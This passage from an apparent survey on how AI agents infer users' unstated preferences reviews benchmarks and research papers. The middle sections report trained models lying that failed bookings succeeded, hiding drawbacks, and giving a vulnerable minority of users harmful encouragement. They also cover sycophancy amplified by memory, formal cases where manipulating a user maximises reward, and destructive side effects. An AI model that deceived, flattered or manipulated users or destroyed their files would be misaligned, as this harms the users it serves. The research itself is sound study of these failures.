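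None of these models is current in late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. Zhao and colleagues also wrote every question so that a generic answer would likely go against the user's preference. The scores therefore don't show how often models go against preferences in ordinary use, and a model that applied every preference it had been given to every question would do very well.

### Working out an unstated preference

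An agent making a booking often needs a detail the user has never given. Suppose a user has booked a cheap restaurant, visited a free attraction and rented a compact car, and now asks for a flight. No earlier session involved flights, but economy class seems a sensible guess. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests whether agents can make such guesses. Its benchmark has 4,695 requests and 459 user histories of about 15 sessions each.

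In the recall tests, the missing setting appears several times in the history, so the agent can copy it. In the induction tests it appears once, so the agent has to look in the user's other choices for evidence that it was a habit and not an accident. In the transfer tests it never appears. The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100, for five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, when the request itself contained no clues.

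| What the agent had | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history in its prompt | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Passages found by search | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Mem0, a store of extracted facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| A-MEM, a set of linked notes | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

Every method does much worse on transfer than on recall. Search works poorly in the flight example because a search for "flight" won't find the cheap restaurant. A-MEM's notes helped considerably when the agent could reuse a setting, but not when it had to generalise.

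PREFINE, the researchers' own method, keeps one short hypothesis about the user, such as "chooses low-cost options". After each session, a language model proposes a new version, and a second step checks it against the full record of sessions. If the hypothesis is unsupported by the evidence or too narrow to be useful, the model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. In a test on three of the models, PREFINE scored 57.9 with this check. Without it, a single proposal scored 21.5 and five rounds of rewriting scored 13.4, both worse than the 29.7 from putting the whole history in the prompt with no hypothesis.

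All the methods had more trouble when a history included choices that went against the user's main preference, such as an expensive hotel chosen by someone who usually saves money. Almost half the histories included such choices. On transfer tests with these histories, PREFINE scored only 17.4 on the missing settings, compared with 12.3 for the whole history and 8.6 for A-MEM.

The benchmark covers only five preferences, and Yoon and colleagues built its users from existing dialogues. Its answer key is also correct only if tastes carry over from one kind of purchase to another. A traveler may rent small cars because they are easy to park, yet happily pay for a better seat on a long flight. An agent that asked the traveler about the seat would get no credit, though asking might be the best choice.

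### Counting choices

For choices that a user makes repeatedly, the agent may not need a written description. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) compared language-model memory with a simple table of counts. Their simulated users made requests such as "Order me a cappuccino", and the agent had to pick one of six suitable tools. For each user and type of request, the table records how often the agent tried each tool and how often the user was happy with it. The agent then picks the tool with the highest success rate. A language model identifies the type of request and checks whether the user named a tool. If the user did, the agent uses that tool regardless of the counts.

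Gan and colleagues also tested a more sophisticated version, called a bandit, which gives a bonus to tools the agent has rarely tried so that it can discover if the user would prefer one of them. The table shows accuracy on new requests after 500 rounds with 50 simulated users, using Qwen3-30B as the language model.

| Method | One fixed favourite (%) | Varying choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no memory | 23.9 | 24.3 |
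| Language model with the last five successes | 27.2 | 25.4 |
| Language model with the full log | 53.4 | 32.9 |
| Language model with the bandit's estimates | 34.1 | 26.4 |
| Counts, unless the user names a tool | 82.5 | 41.6 |
| Bandit, unless the user names a tool | 84.3 | 46.2 |

The most surprising result, in the fourth row, is that the language model chose badly even with good estimates of the user's tastes in its prompt. A system that simply followed the bandit's choices did far better. As in PREFEVAL, models often failed to apply information they already had.

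The scores in the last column are low partly because those users chose at random among several tools, so even perfect knowledge of their habits wouldn't predict every choice. The main experiment favoured counting because tastes were stable and the agent got a clear yes or no after every choice, which few real users would provide. A table of coffee orders also contains nothing about flights, so counting can't replace the generalisation that PREFINE attempts. An agent could reasonably use counts for routine choices and a written hypothesis for new ones.

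### Tastes in how the agent works

People also differ in how they want an agent to behave while it works. One owner may want to approve every step of the laptop job, while another wants to hear nothing until it is finished. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 such attributes with 31 possible settings, including how often the agent asks for confirmation, how fast it goes and how it handles errors. Each of the paper's simulated users has one of these settings and shows it only through behaviour. For example, a user who likes a fast pace may put the entire task into one short message.

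The agents in this test have to send confirmations and explanations through the same kind of structured call they use for other tools, so the researchers can compare an agent's sequence of calls with the one that suits the user. Language models also rate each conversation from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of the experience, such as timing and mental effort. Agents that took preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on average. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 3.75 to 4.19, and Claude Opus 4.5 only from 3.57 to 3.70. A separate score for how well the agent's behaviour matched the preference rose by 18.5%. The models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.52 to 0.78, depending on the aspect, so they are a reasonable but imperfect guide to what people would think.

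These tastes affect whether the agent should ask. In the earlier laptop example, the answer about old-projects was worth 5.4 points, and asking subtracted 1. For an owner who hates interruptions, asking might subtract 3. The agent should still ask before deleting anything permanently, but it should skip questions with less at stake.

### Asking for later sessions

The agent in that example also had no reason to ask whether the owner wanted its report as a list or a table, since the answer would gain 0.5 points and asking would lose 1. But if it will write her a report every month, it can use the answer each time. After three reports, the answer has gained 1.5 points, and the agent lost only 1 point by asking.

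Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, turn this into a rule for agents that book travel, shop and arrange meetings. In their example, knowing a user's seat preference improves each flight booking by 0.05, and asking costs 0.15. An agent that considers one booking at a time never asks, however often the user flies. Over four flights, though, the answer is worth 0.20. They define the value of learning a missing preference m as

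V(m) = E[Σ ΔU(τ_k; m)] − C(m)

ΔU(τ_k; m) is the improvement in a later task τ_k from knowing m, and the sum covers all the later tasks the agent expects. C(m) is the burden of asking, which includes the user's effort and the risk of disclosing something sensitive. If every use brings the same gain g, asking is worthwhile when the expected number of uses exceeds C/g, which is 3 in the seat example.

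To estimate this, a language model picks up to ten unknown preferences that might matter and predicts how often each of 16 types of task will come up. For each preference, the system solves sample tasks with and without the user's answer, averaging over the answers the user might give. It multiplies the average gain by the expected number of uses and subtracts a penalty for asking. Then it asks the question with the highest value relative to its penalty, updates its estimates, and repeats until no question is worth asking or it reaches its limit for the session.

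Wang and colleagues tested the method on 180 simulated users with ten tasks each. Every task earned between 0 and 1 point, and the final score subtracted penalties for asking questions.

| Strategy | Questions per user | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Ask what a language model considers important | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Count only the current task | 2.0 | 6.66 |
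| Count later tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Know the answers and future tasks in advance | 2.1 | 7.06 |

The new method scored slightly higher than the one that counts only the current task, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences that were worth learning and easy enough to ask about were like the seat preference, where no single task justified the question. The current-task method learned 5.1% of these, and the new method learned 80.3%. Among the 120 users with at least one such preference, the users the new method is meant for, its advantage was larger, at 0.26.

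The new method also asked too many questions. The strategy with perfect knowledge learned only 44.9% of those preferences but did better, and 39% of the new method's questions turned out to be useless within the ten tasks. The language model's predictions about future tasks did not help, because assuming that all types of task were equally likely gave the same score. The perfect-knowledge strategy never asked about any of these preferences before a task needed it. An agent could therefore wait to ask about seats until its owner books a flight, as long as it considers her later flights when deciding whether to ask.

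All the users were simulated and gave clear answers, and the agent had a full list of the preferences a user might have. Real people may be vague, or may wonder why booking a hotel involves a question about where they like to sit on a plane.

### Tastes where they do not belong

An agent that keeps a record of a user can rely on it too much. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests for three forms of over-personalisation: repeating a preference until the user is tired of it, bringing up private information in the wrong setting, and personalising an answer that didn't need it. On the laptop, an agent might suggest a video-editing program every time the owner asks about storage, mention a folder of medical letters in a message to her employer, or work her love of hiking into an explanation of file formats.

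*OP-Bench* (2026) traces over-personalisation to several parts of the memory cycle. Memory systems retrieved too much, and models then gave the retrieved notes more attention than the user's question, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Memory also made answers to related questions more alike and their wording more deferential, close to flattery. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) requires the model to judge whether the user would want each remembered preference applied to the current request, and it also found widespread over-personalisation.

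These results complicate the lesson from PREFEVAL, where a general reminder to use preferences helped a lot. Every question in PREFEVAL concerns the user's preference, so the reminder can hardly do harm there. In real conversations, most requests have nothing to do with most of the user's tastes, so developers need to test requests where a preference is relevant and requests where it isn't.

### Stale records

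Tastes also change, and a long record can make an agent slow to notice. Suppose an agent has ordered from one coffee shop 40 times, always successfully, and from another twice, with one success. If the user stops liking the first shop, an agent that picks the shop with the higher success rate will get 40 more orders wrong before the two shops are tied at 50%. If it counts only the last 20 orders from each shop, it will get only ten wrong. But if it counts too few orders, a few unusual ones can hide a stable taste.

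A change of mind is easier to handle when the user states it. In a small PREFEVAL test with two Claude 3 models, a user stated one preference and later the opposite. The models followed the later preference more often than when it was the only one in the conversation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated talk of preferences draws more attention to them. Silent changes are harder to handle, particularly if the user just accepts what the agent does, because the agent then treats its own habit as evidence of her taste. Occasionally offering an alternative, as the bandit does, is one way to find out whether her taste has changed.

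### Privacy

A record of a user's tastes also contains personal information about her. The laptop's files could reveal her clients, health and finances, and she never chose to tell the agent much of what it infers from them. Yoon and colleagues warn that a company could use such inferences to steer people's choices rather than to complete their requests.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an agent's visible choices can reveal information from the profile it holds on its user, even when the stored records stay hidden. The more an agent tailors its behaviour to the user, the more that behaviour can reveal about her to other people it deals with on her behalf.

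Developers can limit the harm by storing less. PREFINE's hypothesis adds about 26 tokens to each request, compared with 97 to 1,083 for the other memory and search methods, and its users can read and correct it. Gan and colleagues keep their counts on the user's device, although the requests still go to a remote model. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents ask for consent before collecting preferences and let users see, edit and delete what the agents store. They also penalize their agent for the risk of each disclosure, but the size of that penalty is an assumption, and people differ widely in what they mind a machine knowing about them.

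## Users who have not yet formed a preference

Past choices don't help an agent when the user has not yet formed a preference. Someone buying her first hiking boots may never have heard of lugs, the rubber cleats on the sole, so an agent can't find out how deep she wants them by inference or by asking. The inference and questioning methods described so far all assume that a hidden intent θ exists and that the agent only has to find it. Psychologists have long argued that people often form their preferences while choosing, and that how they are asked affects what they come to prefer.

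### Preferences that depend on the question

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino and published in 1973. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), gives a typical pair:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and otherwise a loss of 24
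- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise a loss of 5

Both bets gain 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. This is probably because naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work with controls meant to discredit it, but people still reversed their preferences. Later experiments eliminated the reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

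In another study that Slovic describes, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. An agent that applied Bayes' rule to their choices would reach a different θ from an agent that asked them for prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book, also titled *The Construction of Preference*, describes people as building preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

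Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. The laptop's owner already wants to keep her thesis before the agent asks about it, but she might well form a view on how to organise 40,000 photographs only when asked.

### CoPref and CoShop

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built a simulated user who starts with few preferences and forms more as she talks to an agent. Their model, CoPref, borrows a distinction from economics between features that buyers can judge before they buy, only after use, or hardly at all. It adapts the three types to conversation:

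- **Search features**, such as price. The user can say what she wants as soon as the agent asks.
- **Experience features**, such as the mood of a film. She has to see examples first.
- **Credence features**, such as the choice between two technical fabrics. She needs an explanation first.

A user can judge products only by the features she has formed a view on so far. Suppose a boot buyer has wide feet and walks on muddy hills, but has decided only that she won't pay more than $150. The agent recommends five pairs within her budget. Two are wide, and one of those also has deep lugs, so it would suit her best. If she knows only her budget, she has a 1 in 5 chance of picking it. Asking her how deep the lugs should be wouldn't help, because she has no view on lugs yet. If the agent shows her a narrow boot next to a wide one, she realises that width matters to her, and her chance rises to 1 in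 2. If it also explains that deep lugs grip better in mud, she picks the right pair.

Saracay and colleagues checked the model with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could answer a question directly or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. Any written preference counted, so some people may have answered just to move on.

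The CoShop benchmark has 300 simulated users based on real customers' histories with clothes, films or books. Each user has a target item, which the real customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed so far. The table shows how often users picked the target and, for clothes, what share of their possible preferences they had formed by then.

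| Model | Preferences formed, clothes (%) | Target picked, clothes (%) | Films (%) | Books (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54 | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48 | 26 | 23 | 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the user's full preferences at the start, compared with about 28% after a conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with users who could answer any question and 27.7% with CoPref users. The models asked questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features without being asked, although their prompts included a summary of the theory. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said clearly. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones from the catalogue,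 users formed 61% of their preferences, up from 44%, and the model's success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

Saracay and colleagues conclude that the agents fail because users learn too little from them, not because the agents can't find items. This fits most of the results, but search matters too. Clothes shoppers formed slightly more preferences with gpt-oss-120b than with GPT-5.2 but ended up with the right item less than half as often. GPT-5.2 searched far more of the catalogue.

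The benchmark also uses a questionable method to sort features. It infers each user's types from her purchases, which makes "waterproof" an experience feature for every clothes shopper, though most people know whether they want a waterproof coat without seeing one. A more serious problem is that the researchers assign each CoPref user's preferences before the conversation starts, so the agent can't talk her into wanting something else, even if it fails to help her discover them.

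### How an agent can gain by changing the user

An agent can influence which boots a buyer wants by what it tells her about them. If it says that deep lugs grip in mud, she will probably want them, but if it says that they wear down faster on pavement, she may choose shallow ones. She could be content with either pair. If developers train the agent to maximise her satisfaction, and the shop mostly stocks boots with shallow lugs, mentioning the wear may earn the agent a higher reward.

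Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned this problem into a formal model. In an assistance game θ stays fixed. In their model, θ is the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions, and it can change at every step:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The transition function gives the probability of the next state and the next θ (the person's state of mind), given the current ones and the agent's action. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so a person may welcome an action in one state of mind and hate it in another.

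In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He would at first rate this at −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at 100 each time. A system that exposes him at each of three steps and adds up his ratings as they come in gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the best policy by that measure is to convert him.

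The numbers don't show what is wrong with this. If we replace the conspiracy theories with morning runs, which many people hate at first and later enjoy, the same numbers would apply to a good coach. Carroll and colleagues, who compare eight objectives for the agent, make this point and argue that any objective involves a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Why it fails |
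|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Her earlier objections don't count at all |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | It can lock in views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The views she would have had without the agent | The agent can't help her improve on those views, and may still influence her |
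| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the agent may not alter how her views develop | Often the agent can do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, with no planning ahead | Some influence pays at once, and the agent is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of views chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of views she could come to hold, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

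Even serving a user's initial wishes can involve changing the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that maximises reward by his initial standard makes him a poet and keeps him one, although as a poet he gives every step a reward of −10.

Having a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably reduce its incentive to influence users. A recommender that looks one step ahead may choose clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later. One that looks further ahead can account for that disappointment, but it can also benefit from slower kinds of influence. Developers who reward whole conversations instead of single replies therefore change which kinds of influence are rewarded, but they don't remove the incentive to influence users.

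These examples are small and invented. They show that influencing the person can be the best policy under a given objective, but not how often trained agents discover that policy. The model also assumes that the agent knows every θ the person could have and how each one arises. This makes the result stronger in one respect, because even an agent that knew exactly what the person would want in each state of mind couldn't tell from that alone which of those wants should count.

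### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such strategies. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks because users who went ahead gave better ratings later.

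The researchers set up a therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) hardly changed.

The remedies worked only partly. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking agent stopped lying but started to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. No real users took part, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to be exploitable. The booking lies also changed what users believed rather than what they wanted. The study is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a vulnerable minority of users,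 but it can't show how large that minority is among real users.

A milder case occurred in a deployed model a few months later, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI later said that each may have helped make the model sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

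Ordinary comparisons between replies seem to be a weaker cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that in three sets of human preference data, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival slightly more often than it was less agreeable, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. But the margin was 23.4 points when users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on replies to their own messages, made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. For the same kind of claim in a dataset from annotators in five countries, it was −2.3 points. So it may matter a great deal who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

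### Sycophancy with memory and long conversations

An agent can become more agreeable without further training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had five models answer requests for personal advice with and without each student's chat history. Another model judged whether the replies pointed out any fault on the advice-seeker's part.

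Excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini when the models were given a memory profile distilled from a student's past conversations. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves, and 15% more agreeable even when given invented conversations unrelated to the student. In a separate test on political explanations, replies leaned further towards the students' views only when the model could infer those views accurately. The ability to infer a user's views, which an agent needs to serve her, therefore also lets it reflect her opinions back at her.

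Because the user may be right, Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, a matching user profile placed just before the question raised this inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A personal conversation also raised it, even one from a different person, but long neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. Personal content seems to matter more than length, although Llama 4 Scout's result suggests that some models react to any conversation. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites an earlier study, SycEval, in which models that had once given in to a user often kept agreeing in later turns.

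These experiments measure models' responses, and much less is known about how those responses affect users. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports small but lasting effects even on the median user. If this finding holds up, it resembles the change Carroll and colleagues describe, because the AI shifts the standard by which users judge other people.

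### What the agent could aim for instead

One reply is to judge the agent by what the user would endorse after reflection. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. The first request might reflect her considered view, or she might have since decided that the rule made her miserable. Someone has to decide which conditions count as good reflection, and if people construct their preferences, two equally careful ways of reflecting could lead her to different answers. Asking her afterwards wouldn't resolve this, because Bob would endorse his conversion too. In the casino research, reversals disappeared when people could repeat a choice and see the results, so reflective preferences may be fairly stable for groceries but much less so for surgery, which a patient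 may face only once.

A more modest proposal is that the agent only inform the user and let her decide. This would fix the main failure in CoShop, where models explained too little. But an agent can't tell her everything, and what it selects can steer her without any lie, as in the trained booking agent's question about the weather in New York. Slovic describes the same difficulty for doctors who share decisions with patients. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that such doctors help construct the patient's preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient, but he had no simple rules for this. An agent could at least give the case for and against deep lugs together, and ask about an important choice in two ways. If the answers conflict, it could tell the user so instead of picking the one that suits its plan.

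In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that a person's preferences change, depend on context and are often incomplete, because she may hold values she can't weigh on a single scale. They think an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. A narrow tool would follow the norms of its task, and a general assistant the ideal of a good assistant. By that standard, a shopping agent that hid a boot's drawbacks would be a bad assistant even if its customer never minded.

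This explains what is wrong with converting Bob better than any sum of his ratings does. It doesn't settle what the norms require in hard cases, or whose view prevails when the shop and the customer disagree. Tan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda rather than a decisive argument. An agent with good norms also has to find out which boots the customer wants.

Developers would also have to turn the norms into a training signal, which can bring the original problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules from values such as supportiveness and empathy, which most people would want in an assistant. They trained one version of a small model on rules that emphasised these values and another on rules that suppressed them. The version trained to emphasise them agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the other. The researchers had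 deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The result is therefore a reason for developers to take care in writing such rules, not evidence against having norms.

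## Unstated limits on what an agent may do

A good shopping assistant mentions a boot's drawbacks even if the customer never asks it to. The laptop's owner relies on unstated norms even more, because her request to free up some space states no limits. She didn't tell the agent not to destroy her other files, break the machine, go into her email, or upload her tax returns to a stranger's server. She couldn't list every such limit, and people usually state one only when they think the listener might otherwise cross it.

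An agent that optimises only what somebody wrote down gives no weight to anything else. Suppose it earns one point for each gigabyte it frees, and can delete either 9 GB of temporary files or 60 GB of family photographs. It will delete the photographs, because that earns 51 more points. Since the score gives the photographs no value, the agent will delete any number of them to free one more gigabyte. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this kind of damage a negative side effect. Its example is a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase stands on the shortest path to its goal.

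An agent asked to free up disk space has to work out which changes the owner of the files would mind. If developers penalise every change equally, deleting a browser cache counts as much as deleting a wedding photograph, so the penalty will either stop the agent from freeing up space or fail to protect the photograph. The agent can ask the owner, and it can also look for evidence in her instruction and in how she has arranged her files.

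### The instruction as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that an agent treat its written goal as evidence about the real one. They assume that the designer chose a written reward w because it produces good behaviour in the situations M that she had in mind. If w* is the reward she really cares about, then

P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · average true reward, under w*, of an agent that follows w in M)

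Here β measures how well she chose. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w to a belief about w*.

Suppose the laptop's owner was thinking only of caches and old installers when she typed her request. She would have typed the same words whether she didn't care about her client files or valued each one at 1,000 points. The request is no evidence of how much she values those files, so the agent should remain as unsure of that as it was before. An agent that takes the goal literally would instead give them a value of zero.

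The researchers tested this with a simulated robot that had to cross a landscape to reach a target. The designer had written rewards for grass and dirt, but the robot's new map also contained lava, which she had never considered. A robot that followed the written reward often drove through the lava. Another robot sampled possible true rewards that fitted the written one, chose the route with the best worst-case score across the sample, and generally avoided the lava.

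The robot avoided the lava because it planned for the worst case. Uncertainty alone would not have made it cautious. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximises the average drives through it as before. But an agent on a laptop that assumed the worst about every file nobody had mentioned might hardly be able to delete anything.

### The state people leave behind

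*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a different source of evidence, the state in which people have left their surroundings. In one example, a robot has to reach a door, and a vase stands in the way. The robot has no instructions about vases, but somebody has been living in the room and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it at some point by walking straight through.

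The calculation runs over everything she might have done before the robot arrived:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(start) · Π π_H(a_t | s_t, θ) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The sum covers every history that ends in the present state s₀, and π_H is the user model. Suppose a careless user has a 10% chance of breaking the vase each day and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The vase then has a 4% chance of surviving 30 days with the careless user and a 97% chance with the careful one. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact after 30 days should be about 96% sure that the user cares about it.

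The same reasoning applies to the old-projects folder. Because the folder had gone unused for a year, the agent gave a probability of 0.1 that the owner still needed it. Suppose the disk's records show that she has cleared space by hand three times and left the folder alone each time. Assume that she would certainly have kept the folder if she needed it, and that if she didn't, she would have deleted it half the time in each clean-up. An unneeded folder then had a 1 in 8 chance of surviving all three. The odds that she needs it go from 1:9 to 8:9, and the probability rises to 0.47. If deletion is permanent, the agent clearly should ask her first.

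This method can also reveal that a change is welcome. In one of Shah's tests, the robot inferred from the state of the room that the person had been using up batteries to keep a toy train running, and that it could therefore use the next one. A penalty on irreversible changes would have discouraged it from doing so.

The state of a person's surroundings is evidence of what she wants only if she could have acted differently. An intact vase in a corner she never passes shows nothing about her wishes, and neither does a folder she has forgotten. A new cloud account contains little evidence of anyone's preferences. The experiments were also limited to small grid worlds where the robot knew how every action worked. Still, an agent can easily look for signs of effort. Someone who has sorted client folders by year and name probably wants to keep them, while three copies of the same installer in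 a downloads folder don't suggest that kind of care.

### A test of unstated requirements

Language models already know that people value their photographs, so they may not need a formal method to infer it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether agents act on such knowledge. They sort unstated requirements into four categories:

- **Implicit reasoning.** A user who turns on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts.
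- **Catastrophic risk.** A request to delete old documents to free up space doesn't extend to active projects or files without a backup.
- **Privacy and security.** Before an agent forwards an email thread to a new supplier, it should remove internal comments about pricing.
- **Accessibility.** If a user with poor eyesight wants help with a video call, the agent should also set larger text and higher contrast.

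The 205 scenarios take place on a simulated iPhone, with actions based on Apple's Shortcuts app. Each scenario has a text file that describes the apps and settings, how they respond, and some hidden rules. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following this file. The agent sees the request and the available actions, but it has to query the phone to learn the phone's current state. It can take up to 50 steps. GPT-5.2 then checks the agent's actions and the final settings against a list of criteria, usually three to five.

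In one scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The user mentions only connecting the AirPods and sharing them. The agent also has to switch to mono so that both earbuds play the full sound, centre the left-right balance, and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound switches to mono.

To pass a scenario, an agent must meet every criterion. The table gives pass rates in percent for six of the 16 models.

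| Model | All | Implicit reasoning | Catastrophic risk | Privacy | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 41.4 | 48.2 | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 45.7 | 35.7 | 30.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 21.2 |

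The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, failed more than half the scenarios, although it met 72.7% of the criteria on average. Its lead over GPT-5 is well within the margin of error. GPT-5.1 did much worse than the older GPT-5, so newer models aren't always better at this. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's pass rate by 1.5 points but lowered GPT-5's by 3.4.

Many failures happened because agents didn't check the situation before acting. When a user wanted captions for a lecture, most agents enabled captions on the phone without checking where the lecture was playing. It was playing on an Apple TV, which had its own caption settings. In a task about archiving old documents, 68% of agents didn't check each file's review status and so archived papers that were waiting for legal review. In other cases, agents did only part of the task. In the earbud scenarios, 89% switched to mono but only 11% also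 centred the balance. In 64% of the requests that applied to a limited period, such as an editing session, agents made no plan to restore the original setting.

These pass rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. A language model wrote the first drafts of the scenarios and made them harder until the agent under test failed. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and another passed. The agents also couldn't ask questions. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026.

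Some of the criteria are open to dispute. The owner of the iPhone in the earbud scenario had set the balance far to the right in the accessibility settings, and the agent had to centre it. But people with weak hearing in one ear use that setting, so a person would ask whether the balance was deliberate. By Shah's reasoning, an unusual setting that somebody chose on purpose is evidence that she wants it. The benchmark applies this principle elsewhere, penalising agents that fail to restore a user's background sounds.

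### Tracing each action to its source

She and colleagues work from the agent's actions instead of the user's wishes. Before a tool runs, their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks whether the action can be traced to the user's request, the tool's documentation or the results of earlier steps. It has three stages:

1. **The tool.** Does this tool serve a step that contributes to the request? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel and the agent proposes to send him money, the check fails.
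2. **The details.** Does each value come from the context? An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30. But $1,700 passes if she owes two months' rent at $850, because the value only has to follow from the evidence. The system skips text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.
3. **The interpretation.** Does the context support any other action equally well? If so, the agent is guessing, and the system blocks the action so that the user can clarify.

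A language model makes these judgements. In the third stage, the system hides the proposed action from the model to keep it from just justifying the agent's choice. The system does not check tools that only read information.

The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard on records of agents at work, using 11 language models as the judge. They compared it with a prompt that only asked whether an action was misaligned and a single prompt that described all three checks. The table gives averages in percent.

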